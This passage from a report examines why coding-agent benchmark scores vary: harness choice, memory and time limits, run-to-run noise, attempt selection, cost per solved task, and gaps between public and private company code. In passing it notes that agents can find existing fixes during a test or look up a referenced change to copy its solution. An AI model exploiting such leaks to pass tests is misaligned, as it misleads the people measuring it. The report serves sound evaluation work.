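Claude Sonnet 4 gained 25.1 points and went from well behind GPT-5 to slightly ahead of it. GPT-5 at high effort had submitted no patch in 394 of its 541 failures under the tight limits. A model that classified these failures attributed most of them to tool misuse, but an agent with more turns has more chances to recover from that kind of mistake.

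In its audit of Pro, OpenAI emphasized the 57-point rise from this 23.3% to Claude Mythos 5's 80.3%. GPT-5's results make it possible to split that rise into parts:

| Step | Points |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 with tight limits, from medium to high effort | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 at high effort, from tight to loose limits | 15.9 |
| From GPT-5 with loose limits to Mythos 5 | 38.5 |

Up to 18.5 points, or about a third of the rise, could therefore come from more generous conditions rather than better models. This bound is rough. Deng and colleagues first reported a GPT-5 score of 36.3% under the looser limits, not 41.8%, though they called those runs preliminary. If 36.3% is the better figure, the looser limits added only 10.4 points.

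The effect also depends on the model. Sonnet 4 gained more, and the effect on Mythos 5 is unknown but could easily be large. Dan and colleagues spent an average of $2.90 per task when they ran Claude Code on the repaired version of Pro, so the old $2 limit would have cut off many of those attempts.

Another estimate of the rise starts from Claude Sonnet 4.5's 43.6%, the best score with the looser limits in Deng and colleagues' paper. From there to 80.3% is 36.7 points. Most of the rise remains either way, but the 36.7 points include any effect of moving from SWE-agent to Anthropic's own setup, and of any existing fixes that agents found during the test.

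### Independent reruns of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus

CAIS ran several models on Pro's public tasks in Terminus-2, a plain harness that gives the model only a command line. Each task had 8 processors, 16 GB of memory and a limit of 100 minutes. To check its setup, CAIS also ran OpenAI's models in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. The last column below comes from the public leaderboard that Deng and colleagues maintain at Scale AI:

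| Model | CAIS, Terminus-2 | CAIS, Codex | Developer's report | Scale AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% | 59.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% | – |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | – | 53.4% | 51.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | – | 51.6% | 45.9% |

The choice of harness mattered most for the small models. GPT-5.4 nano scored 14.7 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, while the full GPT-5.4 scored 4.2 points higher. In Codex, which is OpenAI's own harness, CAIS's score for nano was within 0.3 points of OpenAI's figure. The Terminus-2 results alone would have made that figure look greatly exaggerated. CAIS's other two Codex scores are 3.0 and 3.7 points below OpenAI's, and either chance or CAIS's blocks on existing fixes could explain those gaps.

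Outside evaluators sometimes measure higher scores than developers report for their own models. CAIS measured 56.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, 3.3 points above Anthropic's figure, and Scale AI measured 59.1% for GPT-5.4, also above OpenAI's figure. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

Scale AI's 51.9% for Opus 4.6 comes from yet another setup. The leaderboard mixes conditions because Scale AI changed its method as it added models. Some entries used SWE-agent with a spending cap and 50 turns, while others used it with no spending cap and up to 250 turns. Five recent entries, including GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, used mini-SWE-agent instead. Scale AI marks the differences with grey text and asterisks but ranks all the models in one list, probably because rerunning every old model would be expensive.

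This can produce odd rankings. GPT-5.2 appears at 29.9%, almost 12 points below the older GPT-5. The list gives a reasoning effort for GPT-5 but not for GPT-5.2, so the gap may be due more to the settings than to the models.

### The same agent, run ten times

An increase in score after a change of harness or hardware means little unless it is larger than the variation between identical runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this variation on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They tested three open-weight models in two harnesses and at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its next word. They ran each combination ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

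The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the model and harness. In one harness, Qwen3-32B scored from 21.4% to 26.4%. The median standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points.

Even at temperature 0, which should make a model's output identical every time, tiny differences in how servers do the arithmetic can change a word. On one Django task, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens (words or parts of words). The first run then continued with "Let me search", looked in a single file, and put its new code in the wrong place. The second continued with "Let me check", searched the whole directory, and solved the task. Using temperature 0 to reduce noise can also lower scores. In one harness, it lowered the average score of another model, DeepSWE-preview, from 31.4% to 20.4%.

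Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs an evaluator needs to detect a real difference between two agents on the same tasks. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the number of runs of each agent is about

15.7 × (s / d)²

where s is the standard deviation between runs and d is the true difference, both in points. With s at 1.5, a 5-point difference takes two runs of each agent, a 2-point difference takes nine, and a 1-point difference takes 36. These numbers cover only the noise between runs. The sampling error from having a limited set of tasks comes on top.

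The agents in this study were weak by current standards, with average scores of up to about 64%. Agents that solve nearly every task have less room to vary, but scores on harder tasks can still differ widely between runs. On one task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a computer-use benchmark, the same model earned between 0% and 68% of the available credit, even though every run started from the same state.

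### Memory, processors and time limits

Anthropic noticed that its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard, and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of problems with its computers. Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system guaranteed that amount but shut down any container that exceeded it, even for a moment, while the leaderboard's system tolerated short spikes.

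Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment that ran the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six resource settings, from a strict limit to no limit. Removing the limit raised the score by 6 points, more than chance would explain.

The gain had two causes. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the extra room mostly prevented crashes. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score barely moved because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, errors fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4 points, because agents could now use approaches that needed a lot of memory. On one statistics task, some models start by installing a large set of Python packages, and under a strict limit they run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Other models write the code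 for the mathematics themselves and stay within the limit.

A memory limit can favour one model's habits over another's. Tight and generous limits are both reasonable, since a company might care about efficient agents or about what an agent can do with a powerful machine. But they test different things, and readers can't tell which one a score measures unless the limit is reported with it.

Anthropic varied the memory on 227 SWE-bench tasks, with ten attempts at each. Five times the normal memory raised the score by only 1.54 points, which makes sense because most of these tasks involve small edits and light tests. Anthropic recommends being sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups. It tested the effect thoroughly only on its own models.

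Anthropic later tripled the memory limit for Claude Fable 5's run on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Tripling the limit made no significant difference to the score in this study, so it probably did little to inflate Fable 5's result.

Time limits can have a similar effect. Terminal-Bench 4.0 uses Anthropic's method and gives every task an eight-hour limit, which the strongest models rarely reach. With shorter limits, the speed of the provider's servers can affect the result. Anthropic noticed that its pass rates seemed to vary with the time of day, perhaps because of traffic, but it didn't measure this formally.

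### How much the harness matters

Public leaderboards suggest that the harness can greatly affect a model's score. *Terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, a post on LessWrong, compared entries on Terminal-Bench 2.0 that used the same model. Claude Haiku 4.5's scores differed by 22 points between two harnesses, and Claude Opus 4.5's by 15 points across four. Gemini 3 Pro's scores differed by only 4 points.

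Controlled experiments usually find smaller differences. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three harnesses: Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal mini-SWE-agent. They also repeated runs with nothing changed. All seven models attempted the 45 Verified tasks that should take a person more than an hour, and four also attempted most of the rest.

On the 45 hard tasks, a typical rerun changed 13% of results from pass to fail or the reverse. Switching harnesses also changed 13%, while switching models changed 26%. No harness was best overall. On the larger set, the average difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent across four models was 0.2 points, even though Claude Code sends about 20 times as much text in instructions and tool descriptions with every step.

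A few pairings of model and harness did produce clear effects. On the larger set, Qwen3.8-27B scored 70.1% in OpenCode, 78.2% in Claude Code and 79.3% in mini-SWE-agent. OpenCode doesn't prompt a model to continue when a reply reaches the maximum length, and 33 of the 34 attempts that ended that way failed. But DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did best in OpenCode on the hard tasks, passing 27 of 45 in both runs, compared with 21 and 20 in mini-SWE-agent.

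Dan and colleagues found the same pattern with three open-weight models on the repaired version of Pro. Switching among three harnesses changed GLM-5.3's score by 0.9 points and Kimi K3's by 1.7, but Inkling's by 7.5. The first two models scored at least 95% in every harness, so their scores had little room to improve.

Differences on leaderboards are larger partly because the entries often differ in more than the harness, such as in the number of attempts or the date of the run. People can also connect a harness to a benchmark badly. Liu and Han cite a result from *Claw-SWE-Bench* in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one. Many published comparisons are also based on only one run of each setup, but CAIS's 14.7-point gap for GPT-5.4 nano is far too large to be run-to-run noise.

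Harnesses seem to matter most when a model is close to a limit. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, tested one harness with two ways of handling a long conversation. The model could see only about 20,000 tokens at a time, which is very little for a coding task. It solved 43 of 169 Verified tasks when the harness supplied the full conversation, and 72 when the harness shortened old tool results and reacted to repeated or stalled work.

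*Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) statistically estimated how much the model and the harness each contributed to the differences among 166 leaderboard runs on Verified. These contributions are hard to separate across the whole leaderboard because 93 of the 111 models appear in only one harness. Among 35 runs in which models and harnesses overlapped enough to compare, the model accounted for 81% of the variance in ability, the harness for 14%, and the particular pairing for 5%. The harness share is very uncertain, with an interval from 2% to 39%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Bulut attributed 88% to the model and 8% to the harness.

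The harness can still matter when comparing two leading models. These shares depend on how much the models differ, and the Verified leaderboard ranges from weak models of 2023 to strong ones of 2026, which makes almost any harness effect look small. Taken at face value, Bulut's estimate for the 35 runs implies that a harness one standard deviation better than average would raise the chance of solving a borderline task from 50% to about 72%. A much smaller effect could determine which of two models a few points apart ranks higher.

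### Reasoning effort, several attempts and cost per task

The benefit of a higher effort setting can depend on the other limits. GPT-5 scored only 2.6 points higher on Pro at high effort than at medium, a difference that could be due to chance, but the extra reasoning had to fit within the same $2 limit. The gain might have been larger with the looser limits.

The effect of switching off reasoning may also depend on the harness. Liu and Han switched it off for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the 45 hard tasks. The model's score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose by 2 to 3 points in the other two harnesses. Eleven points is only five tasks, so this result needs repeating.

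Another way to spend more on a task is to run the agent several times and submit the best patch. The system has to choose that patch without seeing the hidden tests, for example by asking a model to compare the candidates or by running tests that the agent wrote. Bjarnason and colleagues' repeated runs show how much a perfect choice could gain:

| Model | Solved in all five attempts | Average of single attempts | Solved at least once in five |
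|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 15.5% | 34.4% | 52.9% |
| Devstral-2 | 49.1% | 63.5% | 76.2% |

A system that chose a patch at random would score the same as the average single attempt, and one that always recognized a correct patch would match the score in the last column. Real systems usually fall somewhere between. A score of 45% for DeepSWE-preview could therefore come from good selection, with no change to the model, at roughly five times the cost. For someone who wants an agent to work unsupervised, the share of tasks it solves every time may be more relevant than any of these scores.

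Average cost per attempt leaves out the money spent on failures. A better measure is

cost per solved task = average cost per attempt / resolve rate

Liu and Han spent an average of 1.95 yuan per attempt running the model GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard tasks in Claude Code, and 0.54 yuan in OpenCode. The model solved 46% of the tasks in Claude Code and 40% in OpenCode, a difference that could be due to chance. The cost per solved task was 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode. With Claude Opus 5.5, the cost per attempt differed by less than 10% among the three harnesses.

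A simple harness can still use a lot of tokens. mini-SWE-agent sends the shortest instructions, but with DeepSeek-V4-Flash it took 141 steps, compared with 104 in Claude Code. Each step resends the whole conversation, so mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) cites a more extreme case from the Terminal-Bench 2.0 paper, in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 57.8% in one harness with 3.9 million input tokens and 52.1% in another with 256.9 million.

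A model that costs less per token can use far more tokens, so a low price per token doesn't always mean a cheaper run. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens for its leaderboard run, while the larger Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion.

### A common harness or each developer's own

The usual argument for a common harness is that any difference in scores must then come from the models. For this reason, *ProgramBench* (2026) uses mini-SWE-agent, which has no special tools or prompts that could favour one model. The SWE-bench team tested a new group of models in the same harness. In *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, Willison (2026) called the shared prompt important for a fair comparison, but pointed out that the comparison leaves out the quality of the different harnesses.

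The main objection to a common harness is that it may not suit every model equally. Developers train models to use particular tools, and a model may do worse without them. On Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, a benchmark of questions about large codebases, GPT-5.4 scored 40.8% in Codex and 36.3% in mini-SWE-agent, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 33.3% in Claude Code and 30.0% in mini-SWE-agent. Scale Labs concludes that models work best with the tools they were trained on. But each score has a margin of error of about 5 points, so neither comparison is strong evidence on its own.

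The strongest support comes from research that Liu and Han cite, in which models trained on examples from one harness lost up to 29 points when moved to another. CAIS's results for GPT-5.4 mini and nano fit this explanation, but Claude Opus 5.5 gained little from its developer's harness. On 391 Verified tasks, it scored 95.1% in Claude Code and about 93% in the other two harnesses, a difference that wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

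A minimal harness may not be neutral either. Terminus-2 and mini-SWE-agent are both plain command-line harnesses, but runs with them ranked two models in opposite orders on SWE-bench Pro. Opus 4.6 beat GPT-5.4 by 6.2 points in CAIS's runs with Terminus-2, and GPT-5.4 beat Opus 4.6 by 7.2 points in Scale AI's runs with mini-SWE-agent. Chance is unlikely to explain either gap. The harness might not be the whole cause, because the two organizations may also have used different effort settings and time limits, and Scale AI may not have blocked access to existing fixes. Still, each organization used the same harness for both models, and a reader who saw only one of the tables could reasonably have taken its ranking as settled.

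Testing each model in its developer's own harness avoids handicapping it, but makes it impossible to separate the model's effect on the score from that of the software around it. If Claude runs only in Claude Code and GPT only in Codex, a gap between their scores could come from the models or the harnesses.

The two designs suit different purposes. A company choosing between Claude Code and Codex should look at results from those products, since its programmers will use the whole package. A team building its own agent needs to know how the models perform in a harness like the one it plans to use, so results from a common harness are more informative, especially if the two harnesses are similar. For measuring progress over time, it matters most that the old and new models run under the same conditions. The choice of harness matters less, as long as it doesn't hold either model back.

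It would be better to run every model both in a common harness and in its own product, because the gap between the two scores shows how much the model depends on its harness. If only one design is feasible, a lead in a single common harness deserves about as much caution as a lead between two products. Dan and colleagues avoid claiming too much by reporting scores for systems, which they define as a model, an effort setting and a harness together.

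### What a report must disclose

To reproduce a score, another evaluator needs to know at least:

- the exact version of the benchmark, and any tasks left out
- the model version, reasoning effort, temperature and maximum length of a reply
- the harness, its version and any changed settings
- the limits on turns, time and spending
- the guaranteed memory and processing power, and the point at which the system stops a task for exceeding them
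- whether the agent had access to the internet or the project's history
- the number of attempts at each task, how the system chose among them, and what happened to crashed runs
- the number of complete runs and the spread between them

The benchmark version can matter as much as the harness. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and released the repaired tasks as version 2.1. Scores rose by up to 12 points across 19 agents, though the ranking stayed almost the same. Since version 4.0, a change in the first part of Terminal-Bench's version number has meant that evaluators must rerun the agents, a change in the second part has meant that they need only regrade the old attempts, and a change in the third has meant that old scores still stand.

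Limits can also change without a new version number. In July 2026, Scale Labs raised the limit on SWE Atlas from 250 to 500 steps for newer models, which share a leaderboard with older models that had the lower limit. A published description can also be out of date. The settings section of Deng and colleagues' paper gives a maximum of 50 turns, but its main results match the runs that they describe elsewhere as having up to 250. Someone who followed the paper's settings would probably get a much lower score and might wrongly suspect the original result.

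Dan and colleagues come close to full disclosure. They give the version of each harness, the network rules for each stage and the exact second at which they stop an agent. They also publish the grade for every task and the rule for resolving disagreements between two gradings of the same patch. Epoch AI keeps a dated log of changes to its environment and tools on its *SWE-bench Verified* page and notes whether each change should affect existing scores.

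Even with a complete description, outsiders may not rerun a benchmark if it is expensive. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) has only 20 tasks, but each can take an agent many hours, and running the full set five times costs tens of thousands of dollars. Few outsiders can pay that much, so for benchmarks like this one, most may have to rely on the developer's transcripts and results for each task.

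## Results on private and company code

Most of the tasks described so far come from open-source projects, but programmers at companies mostly use agents on private code. Results on private code are also a useful check on public scores, because a model is unlikely to have seen the fixes in training or to know the company's internal libraries, naming conventions and shorthand.

A model may score lower on closed code because it had memorised public fixes, which is the explanation people often give. The closed tasks may also be harder, use languages the model handles less well, or depend on information that only the company's engineers have. Sometimes the evaluator ran the two sets of tasks under different conditions. A small gap may be due to chance.

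### Six results on the private set of SWE-bench Pro

Deng and colleagues report six results on both the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro and the 276 private ones, which Scale AI made from code it bought from 18 early-stage startups:

| Model | Public set | Private set | Drop | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 25.9% | 15.7% | 10.2 points | ±5.3 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 23.3% | 14.9% | 8.4 points | ±5.2 |
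| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 points | ±5.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 8.5 points | ±4.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.5% | 10.1% | 3.4 points | ±4.3 |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 3.6% | 1.3 points | ±2.7 |

The two sets contain different tasks, so a paired comparison isn't possible. The margin on each drop is

1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁) / 731 + p₂(1 − p₂) / 276 )

where p₁ is the public score and p₂ the private one, both as fractions. Opus 4.1's drop is smaller than its margin and could be chance. GPT-5's drop is clearly larger than its margin at either effort setting. (On their results page, Deng and colleagues give a public score of 23.1% in this comparison and 23.3% elsewhere, which makes no real difference.)

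All six scores fell, but the drops aren't independent evidence because all the models attempted the same 276 tasks. If those tasks happen to be hard, every score will be lower.

The margins are also calculated as if the tasks were independent, which probably makes them much too narrow. The public tasks come from only 11 repositories. In some of these, every model solved fewer than 10% of the tasks, while in others some models solved more than half. If a model's success rate varied between repositories with a standard deviation of 10 points, the margin on GPT-5's 8.4-point drop would grow from ±5.2 to about ±9 for a claim about private projects in general, rather than these 18. That margin is larger than the drop, so the drop could be due to which projects Scale AI happened to choose.

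If the gap is real, memorised fixes are probably not the main cause, since OpenAI's probe found few of them in the public set. The mix of programming languages could easily matter more. Models generally did better on Python and Go than on JavaScript and TypeScript. A model that solves 30% of tasks in the first pair of languages and 15% in the second would score 22.5% on an even mix, but 18% if four-fifths of the tasks were in JavaScript or TypeScript. That 4.5-point difference is nearly as large as Opus 4.1's drop. Deng and colleagues analysed results by language, repository and patch size only for the public set, to avoid leaking the private one, so readers can't check whether the language mix differs.

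The test conditions may have widened the gap too, even if they were the same for both sets. With a limit of 50 turns and $2 per task, Sonnet 4 ran out of context in 171 of its 533 failures on public tasks. If unfamiliar startup code takes longer to explore, tight limits will hurt more on the private set. These six results can't show whether looser limits would narrow the gap.

### Private scores from before the looser limits

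GPT-5's private score of 14.9% can't be fairly compared with the 41.8% it scored on the public set, which comes from a run with looser limits and high effort. The private score comes from medium effort. It also almost certainly comes from Deng and colleagues' first runs, which had tight limits, since an early version of their results page already listed it.

The 26.9-point difference splits neatly into three parts:

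| Change | Points |
|---|---|
| From the private to the public set, at medium effort with tight limits | 8.4 |
| From medium to high effort | 2.6 |
| From tight to loose limits | 15.9 |

Private code accounts for less than a third of the apparent gap between the public and private scores. Readers can easily overestimate its effect because the current version of the paper prints the private scores in a table next to public scores from a looser setup. Scale AI also has a separate leaderboard for private scores, but newer public and private scores are worth comparing only if both came from the same setup.

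The private set may be more useful for checking whether improvements carry over than for measuring the gap between public and private scores at one time. From GPT-4o to Opus 4.1, the public score rose by 17.8 points and the private score by 14.2, or 80% as much. From GPT-4o to GPT-5 at high effort, the rises were 21.0 and 12.1 points, or 58% as much. These percentages have wide margins of error, but they suggest that more than half of the public gain was real improvement that carried over to unseen code.

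### Requests from Meta's engineers

Several companies have built tests from their own code, usually to decide which agents to give their engineers. Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues (2026) at Meta built *ProdCodeBench* (renamed Harvest in a later version of the paper) from requests that engineers had typed to an AI coding assistant. They kept only conversations with a single request and used the editor's records to link each one to the code change that Meta later merged.

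The agent receives the engineer's exact words, which often require inside knowledge to understand. For example, "GK" is short for gatekeeper, Meta's name for a switch that turns a feature on or off. The agent's success is measured by hidden tests, without a language model as judge.

Meta keeps its code in one enormous repository, and some of the tools for working on it expire within weeks. This makes it hard to use SWE-bench's method of recreating the code as it was before an old change. Jha and colleagues instead undo the change in the current code and give the agent the resulting version. They drop the task if later changes interfere with undoing the old one.

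These filters cut tens of thousands of code changes to 132 tasks. The remaining tasks are probably easier than the average request, because each was clear enough for an assistant to act on without a follow-up question, and an engineer had kept enough of the assistant's code to merge it. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are probably cleaner and better specified than Meta's work in general.

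Five models attempted every task in Meta's test three times and scored between 42.9% and 58.2%. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro finished within about a point of one another, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were clearly behind. The same three models rank above the other two on Deng and colleagues' public leaderboard for SWE-bench Pro, but their scores there span 13 points, from 59.1% for GPT-5.4 to 46.1% for Gemini. Meta's test could easily miss a 5-point difference but would probably have detected one of 13 points. A company that relied on the public leaderboard might therefore have ruled out Gemini without good reason, at least for work like Meta's.

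Scores from different editions of Meta's benchmark aren't comparable. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 72.2% in an earlier edition, while the newer Opus 4.6 scored at most 58.2% in a later one because Meta had replaced tasks and changed how it selected them.

Meta also tested whether missing context lowered agents' scores. Engineers had written files describing the company's coding conventions and build system. Giving these files to an agent in a basic harness raised its score by 6.4 points, or about eight tasks. The files didn't help in a harness with roughly three times as many tools, perhaps because the agent could find the same information itself. If that is right, part of any gap between public and private scores depends on how well the company has set up its agent.

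### The same method on public and company code

Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compare public and private code more directly in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*. They used the same software to build 242 tasks from 61 public repositories and 56 tasks from a single internal repository at ByteDance. The software reads programmers' conversations with coding agents and groups those that share a goal. AI agents then write a task description and a set of hidden tests.

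A patch has to pass the tests and also meet a quality standard. A language model scores it for clarity, design and fit with the surrounding code. Lu and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Terra three times on each task in three harnesses:

| Harness | Public tasks | ByteDance tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 26.4% | 20.8% | 5.6 points |
| Pi | 26.0% | 17.3% | 8.7 points |
| OpenCode | 25.2% | 15.5% | 9.7 points |

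With only 56 company tasks, the margin of error on each drop is about 10 or 11 points, so none of the drops is clearly more than chance. Programming language also complicates the comparison, because the internal repository is in TypeScript while the public tasks cover 14 languages.

On company code, 12.6% of the patches that passed the tests failed the quality standard, compared with 2.1% on public code. In OpenCode, the drop on tests alone was only about 4 points, and the quality standard accounted for the rest. This fits the idea that agents struggle with a company's unwritten conventions. But the 12.6% is 13 patches out of 103, and a language model judged whether they met the standard.

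Only one model attempted the ByteDance tasks, so the study can't show whether company code changes the ranking of models. The order of the harnesses didn't change, but the differences between them were larger on company code.

### Higher scores on closed code at Databricks

Agents don't always score lower on private code. *Benchmarking Coding Agents on Databricks' Multi-Million Line Codebase*, by Gaba, Mathur and colleagues, describes a benchmark that Databricks, a data and AI company, built to compare agents on quality and price. According to Daniel Vaughan's *Databricks' Internal Coding Benchmark* (2026), the tasks come from merged pull requests in more than ten languages, and tests determine whether an agent succeeds.

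The Decoder's *Databricks makes Chinese open source model GLM 5.2 its default coding engine* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 at high effort passed 85% of Databricks' tasks in one harness and 87% in another. Anthropic's own figure for the same model on the public set of SWE-bench Pro was 69.2%. Databricks probably chose easier tasks or had better tests, so the higher scores don't show that agents do better on code they have never seen. Likewise, a lower private score may reflect harder tasks or worse tests rather than unfamiliar code.

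Databricks found that GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, matched Opus at a lower cost, and made it the company's default. If both models pass most of the tasks, a tie is weak evidence of how they would compare on harder work. The cheaper model may still be the right choice for a company whose typical tasks are this easy. GLM 5.2 scored lowest of four models in every harness on Lu and colleagues' harder public tasks. Opus wasn't one of the other three, so this doesn't contradict Databricks' result.

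The harness had a large effect on cost. Running Opus 4.8 in Pi cost less than half as much as running it in Claude Code, mainly because Pi sent about a third as much text to the model. A public table of resolve rates would not show this saving.

### Human and automatic bug reports at Google

*Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google* (2025) introduces Passerine, a simple agent that resembles SWE-agent but has fewer commands, and tests it on 178 bugs from Google's internal issue tracker. Passerine could fix many of them.

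The bugs that automated tools reported at Google were about as complex as the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, while the bugs that people reported were more complex. Google could therefore get quite different scores from the same agent and codebase depending on how many reports of each kind went into the test, and a single figure for "performance on company code" doesn't show the mix.

### What secrecy protects and what it hides

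Keeping tasks secret makes it hard for a model's developer to train on them, but an agent can still find the answer during the test. Jha and colleagues removed requests such as "address the CI failure on diff D123" because an agent could look up that numbered change and copy the solution. They also warn that a tool for viewing local changes could reveal the fix by showing the agent the edit that undid it.

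Secrecy also prevents anyone without access to the startups' code from auditing the tasks. The private set of SWE-bench Pro may well have flaws like those OpenAI found in the public set. If it has more broken tasks than the public set, that alone could explain part of the drop in scores.

A company can audit its own tasks better than outsiders can. At ByteDance, four engineers who had written the original code reviewed 28 of the 56 tasks. They accepted all the task descriptions they reviewed and nearly all the quality criteria. However, they didn't review the hidden tests, which matter most for the score.

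Lu and colleagues separately checked the tests for 30 public tasks, all of which their software had revised. GPT-6 Astra judged whether each patch was correct. The revised tests still rejected 34% of Terra's correct patches and accepted 24% of its wrong ones. By the earlier formula for grading errors, a true 10-point difference between two models would appear as about 4 points. The error rates may be lower on tasks that didn't need revision. SWE-bench Pro's official tests did no better in a similar check, rejecting 32.5% of correct patches and accepting 40% of wrong ones.

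Meta's tests may be too lenient. The median task has three tests in total, compared with 52 in the original SWE-bench, so the tests are less likely to catch a patch that breaks something else.

Private code at one company may also be a poor guide to private code at another. Startups usually have young codebases and few engineers, and those willing to sell their code may not be typical startups. A bank may have decades-old programs, strict approval rules and a lot of Java. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that Java is underrepresented in SWE-bench Pro. A bank deciding whether to adopt an agent should probably not give the private score much more weight than the public one.

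Differences in how people use agents also matter. Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, collected 4,782 sessions from software engineers who used agents in JetBrains' programming tools. A third of the sessions had at least three user messages, and in these the engineers moved between planning, asking questions about the code, reviewing it and changing it. Three public collections of long sessions had markedly different patterns. Slinko and colleagues conclude that no single mix of tasks is realistic for everyone, and that a benchmark should name the use it is meant to represent.

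### Building a test from past changes

An organization can test agents on its own code, which avoids the question of whose code is representative. It can draw the tasks from its merged changes, ideally recent ones. A random sample of the kinds of work that engineers would give to an agent is better than a selection of favourites. Superconductor's *GPT-5.3 Codex vs Opus 4.6* describes a small test built from pull requests that the company considered great engineering work. Such a sample may be good for comparing style, but it leaves out the routine and messy changes that make up much of the job.

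For each change, someone has to recreate the code as it was before, or undo the change in the current version as Meta does. The agent then needs a request, and the most realistic source is the original ticket or message, but this is often incomplete. In Lu and colleagues' data, 87.6% of tasks relied on something the programmer had added or changed after the opening message. For tasks that spanned several sessions, descriptions based only on that message fully covered 26% of the requirements, compared with 75% for descriptions based on all the conversations. Superconductor had an AI model infer the request from the finished code, which is quick but risks revealing the design.

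Grading is likely to take the most work. Many past changes have no suitable tests, and 57.9% of the reference patches in Lu and colleagues' public tasks didn't touch a test file. Whoever writes or collects the tests can make a few simple checks:

- The tests should fail on the old code and pass with the reference patch, several times in a row.
- An agent that changes nothing should score zero.
- An engineer or agent that hasn't seen the reference patch should attempt the task, and someone should read the result to see whether the tests judged it fairly.

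Running the tests repeatedly matters because some fail at random. Jha and colleagues found that a test could fail once because of a server problem and pass later, which gave agents credit for a fix they hadn't made. They now use a language model to pick out relevant tests before running them. Its choices matched the judgement two human reviewers settled on for 43 of 50 examples. The reviewers had initially agreed on 35.

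Language models can replace tests as graders, but they may favor models from their own developer. Superconductor used Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to grade work by newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so two of the three graders shared a developer with some of the models they graded. Tests avoid this bias, though a person should still read some of the passing patches to see whether the team would merge them.

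The evaluator should also block access to the original change, including through internal search tools and code review pages, and run every agent under the same limits. The evaluator can then use the same tasks for several comparisons. Fullscript's *Benchmarking the agents that write our code* describes a test built from the health company's own repository, which the company used to compare models, compare harnesses, and check whether its written instructions for agents made any difference.

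### How many tasks a comparison needs

A small test can only detect large differences. Suppose two agents attempt the same tasks once each. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of tasks needed is about

7.85 × (q − d²) / d²

Here d is the true difference between the agents' success rates, and q is the share of tasks that exactly one of them solves, both as fractions. In Liu and Han's experiment, described in the previous section, switching models changed 26% of results, so 0.26 is a reasonable starting value for q. Rerunning the same agent changed 13% of results. With those two figures, it is also possible to estimate how much repeated runs help:

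| True difference | Tasks needed, one run each | Tasks needed, three runs each |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 43 | 26 |
| 15 points | 83 | 53 |
| 10 points | 196 | 128 |
| 5 points | 809 | 536 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many tasks. By this estimate, Meta's 132 tasks with three runs each are enough to detect a difference of about 10 points, and ByteDance's 56 are enough to detect one of about 15. This fits Jha and colleagues' advice not to choose among their top three models on scores alone.

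These numbers are optimistic if many of the tasks come from the same part of the codebase, or if the tests often grade solutions incorrectly. If grading errors shrink a true 10-point difference to 5, detecting it takes about four times as many tasks. An organization with 50 tasks might gain more from a week of improving the tests than from adding another 50 tasks of the same quality.

Repeating runs reduces the number of tasks needed by about a third but triples the cost of running them. This is often worthwhile, because a reliable task can take an engineer hours to prepare, while another attempt may cost only a few dollars. More runs can't make up for a very small set of tasks, though, because detecting a 10-point difference would take about 94 tasks even with unlimited runs.

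A test of 50 to 100 tasks is still useful for many teams. It can show that an agent is unsuitable, or that a cheaper one is not far worse. If two agents finish within a few points of each other, the team can reasonably choose on price, speed and how easy the patches are to review.

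## Evidence on computer-use scores

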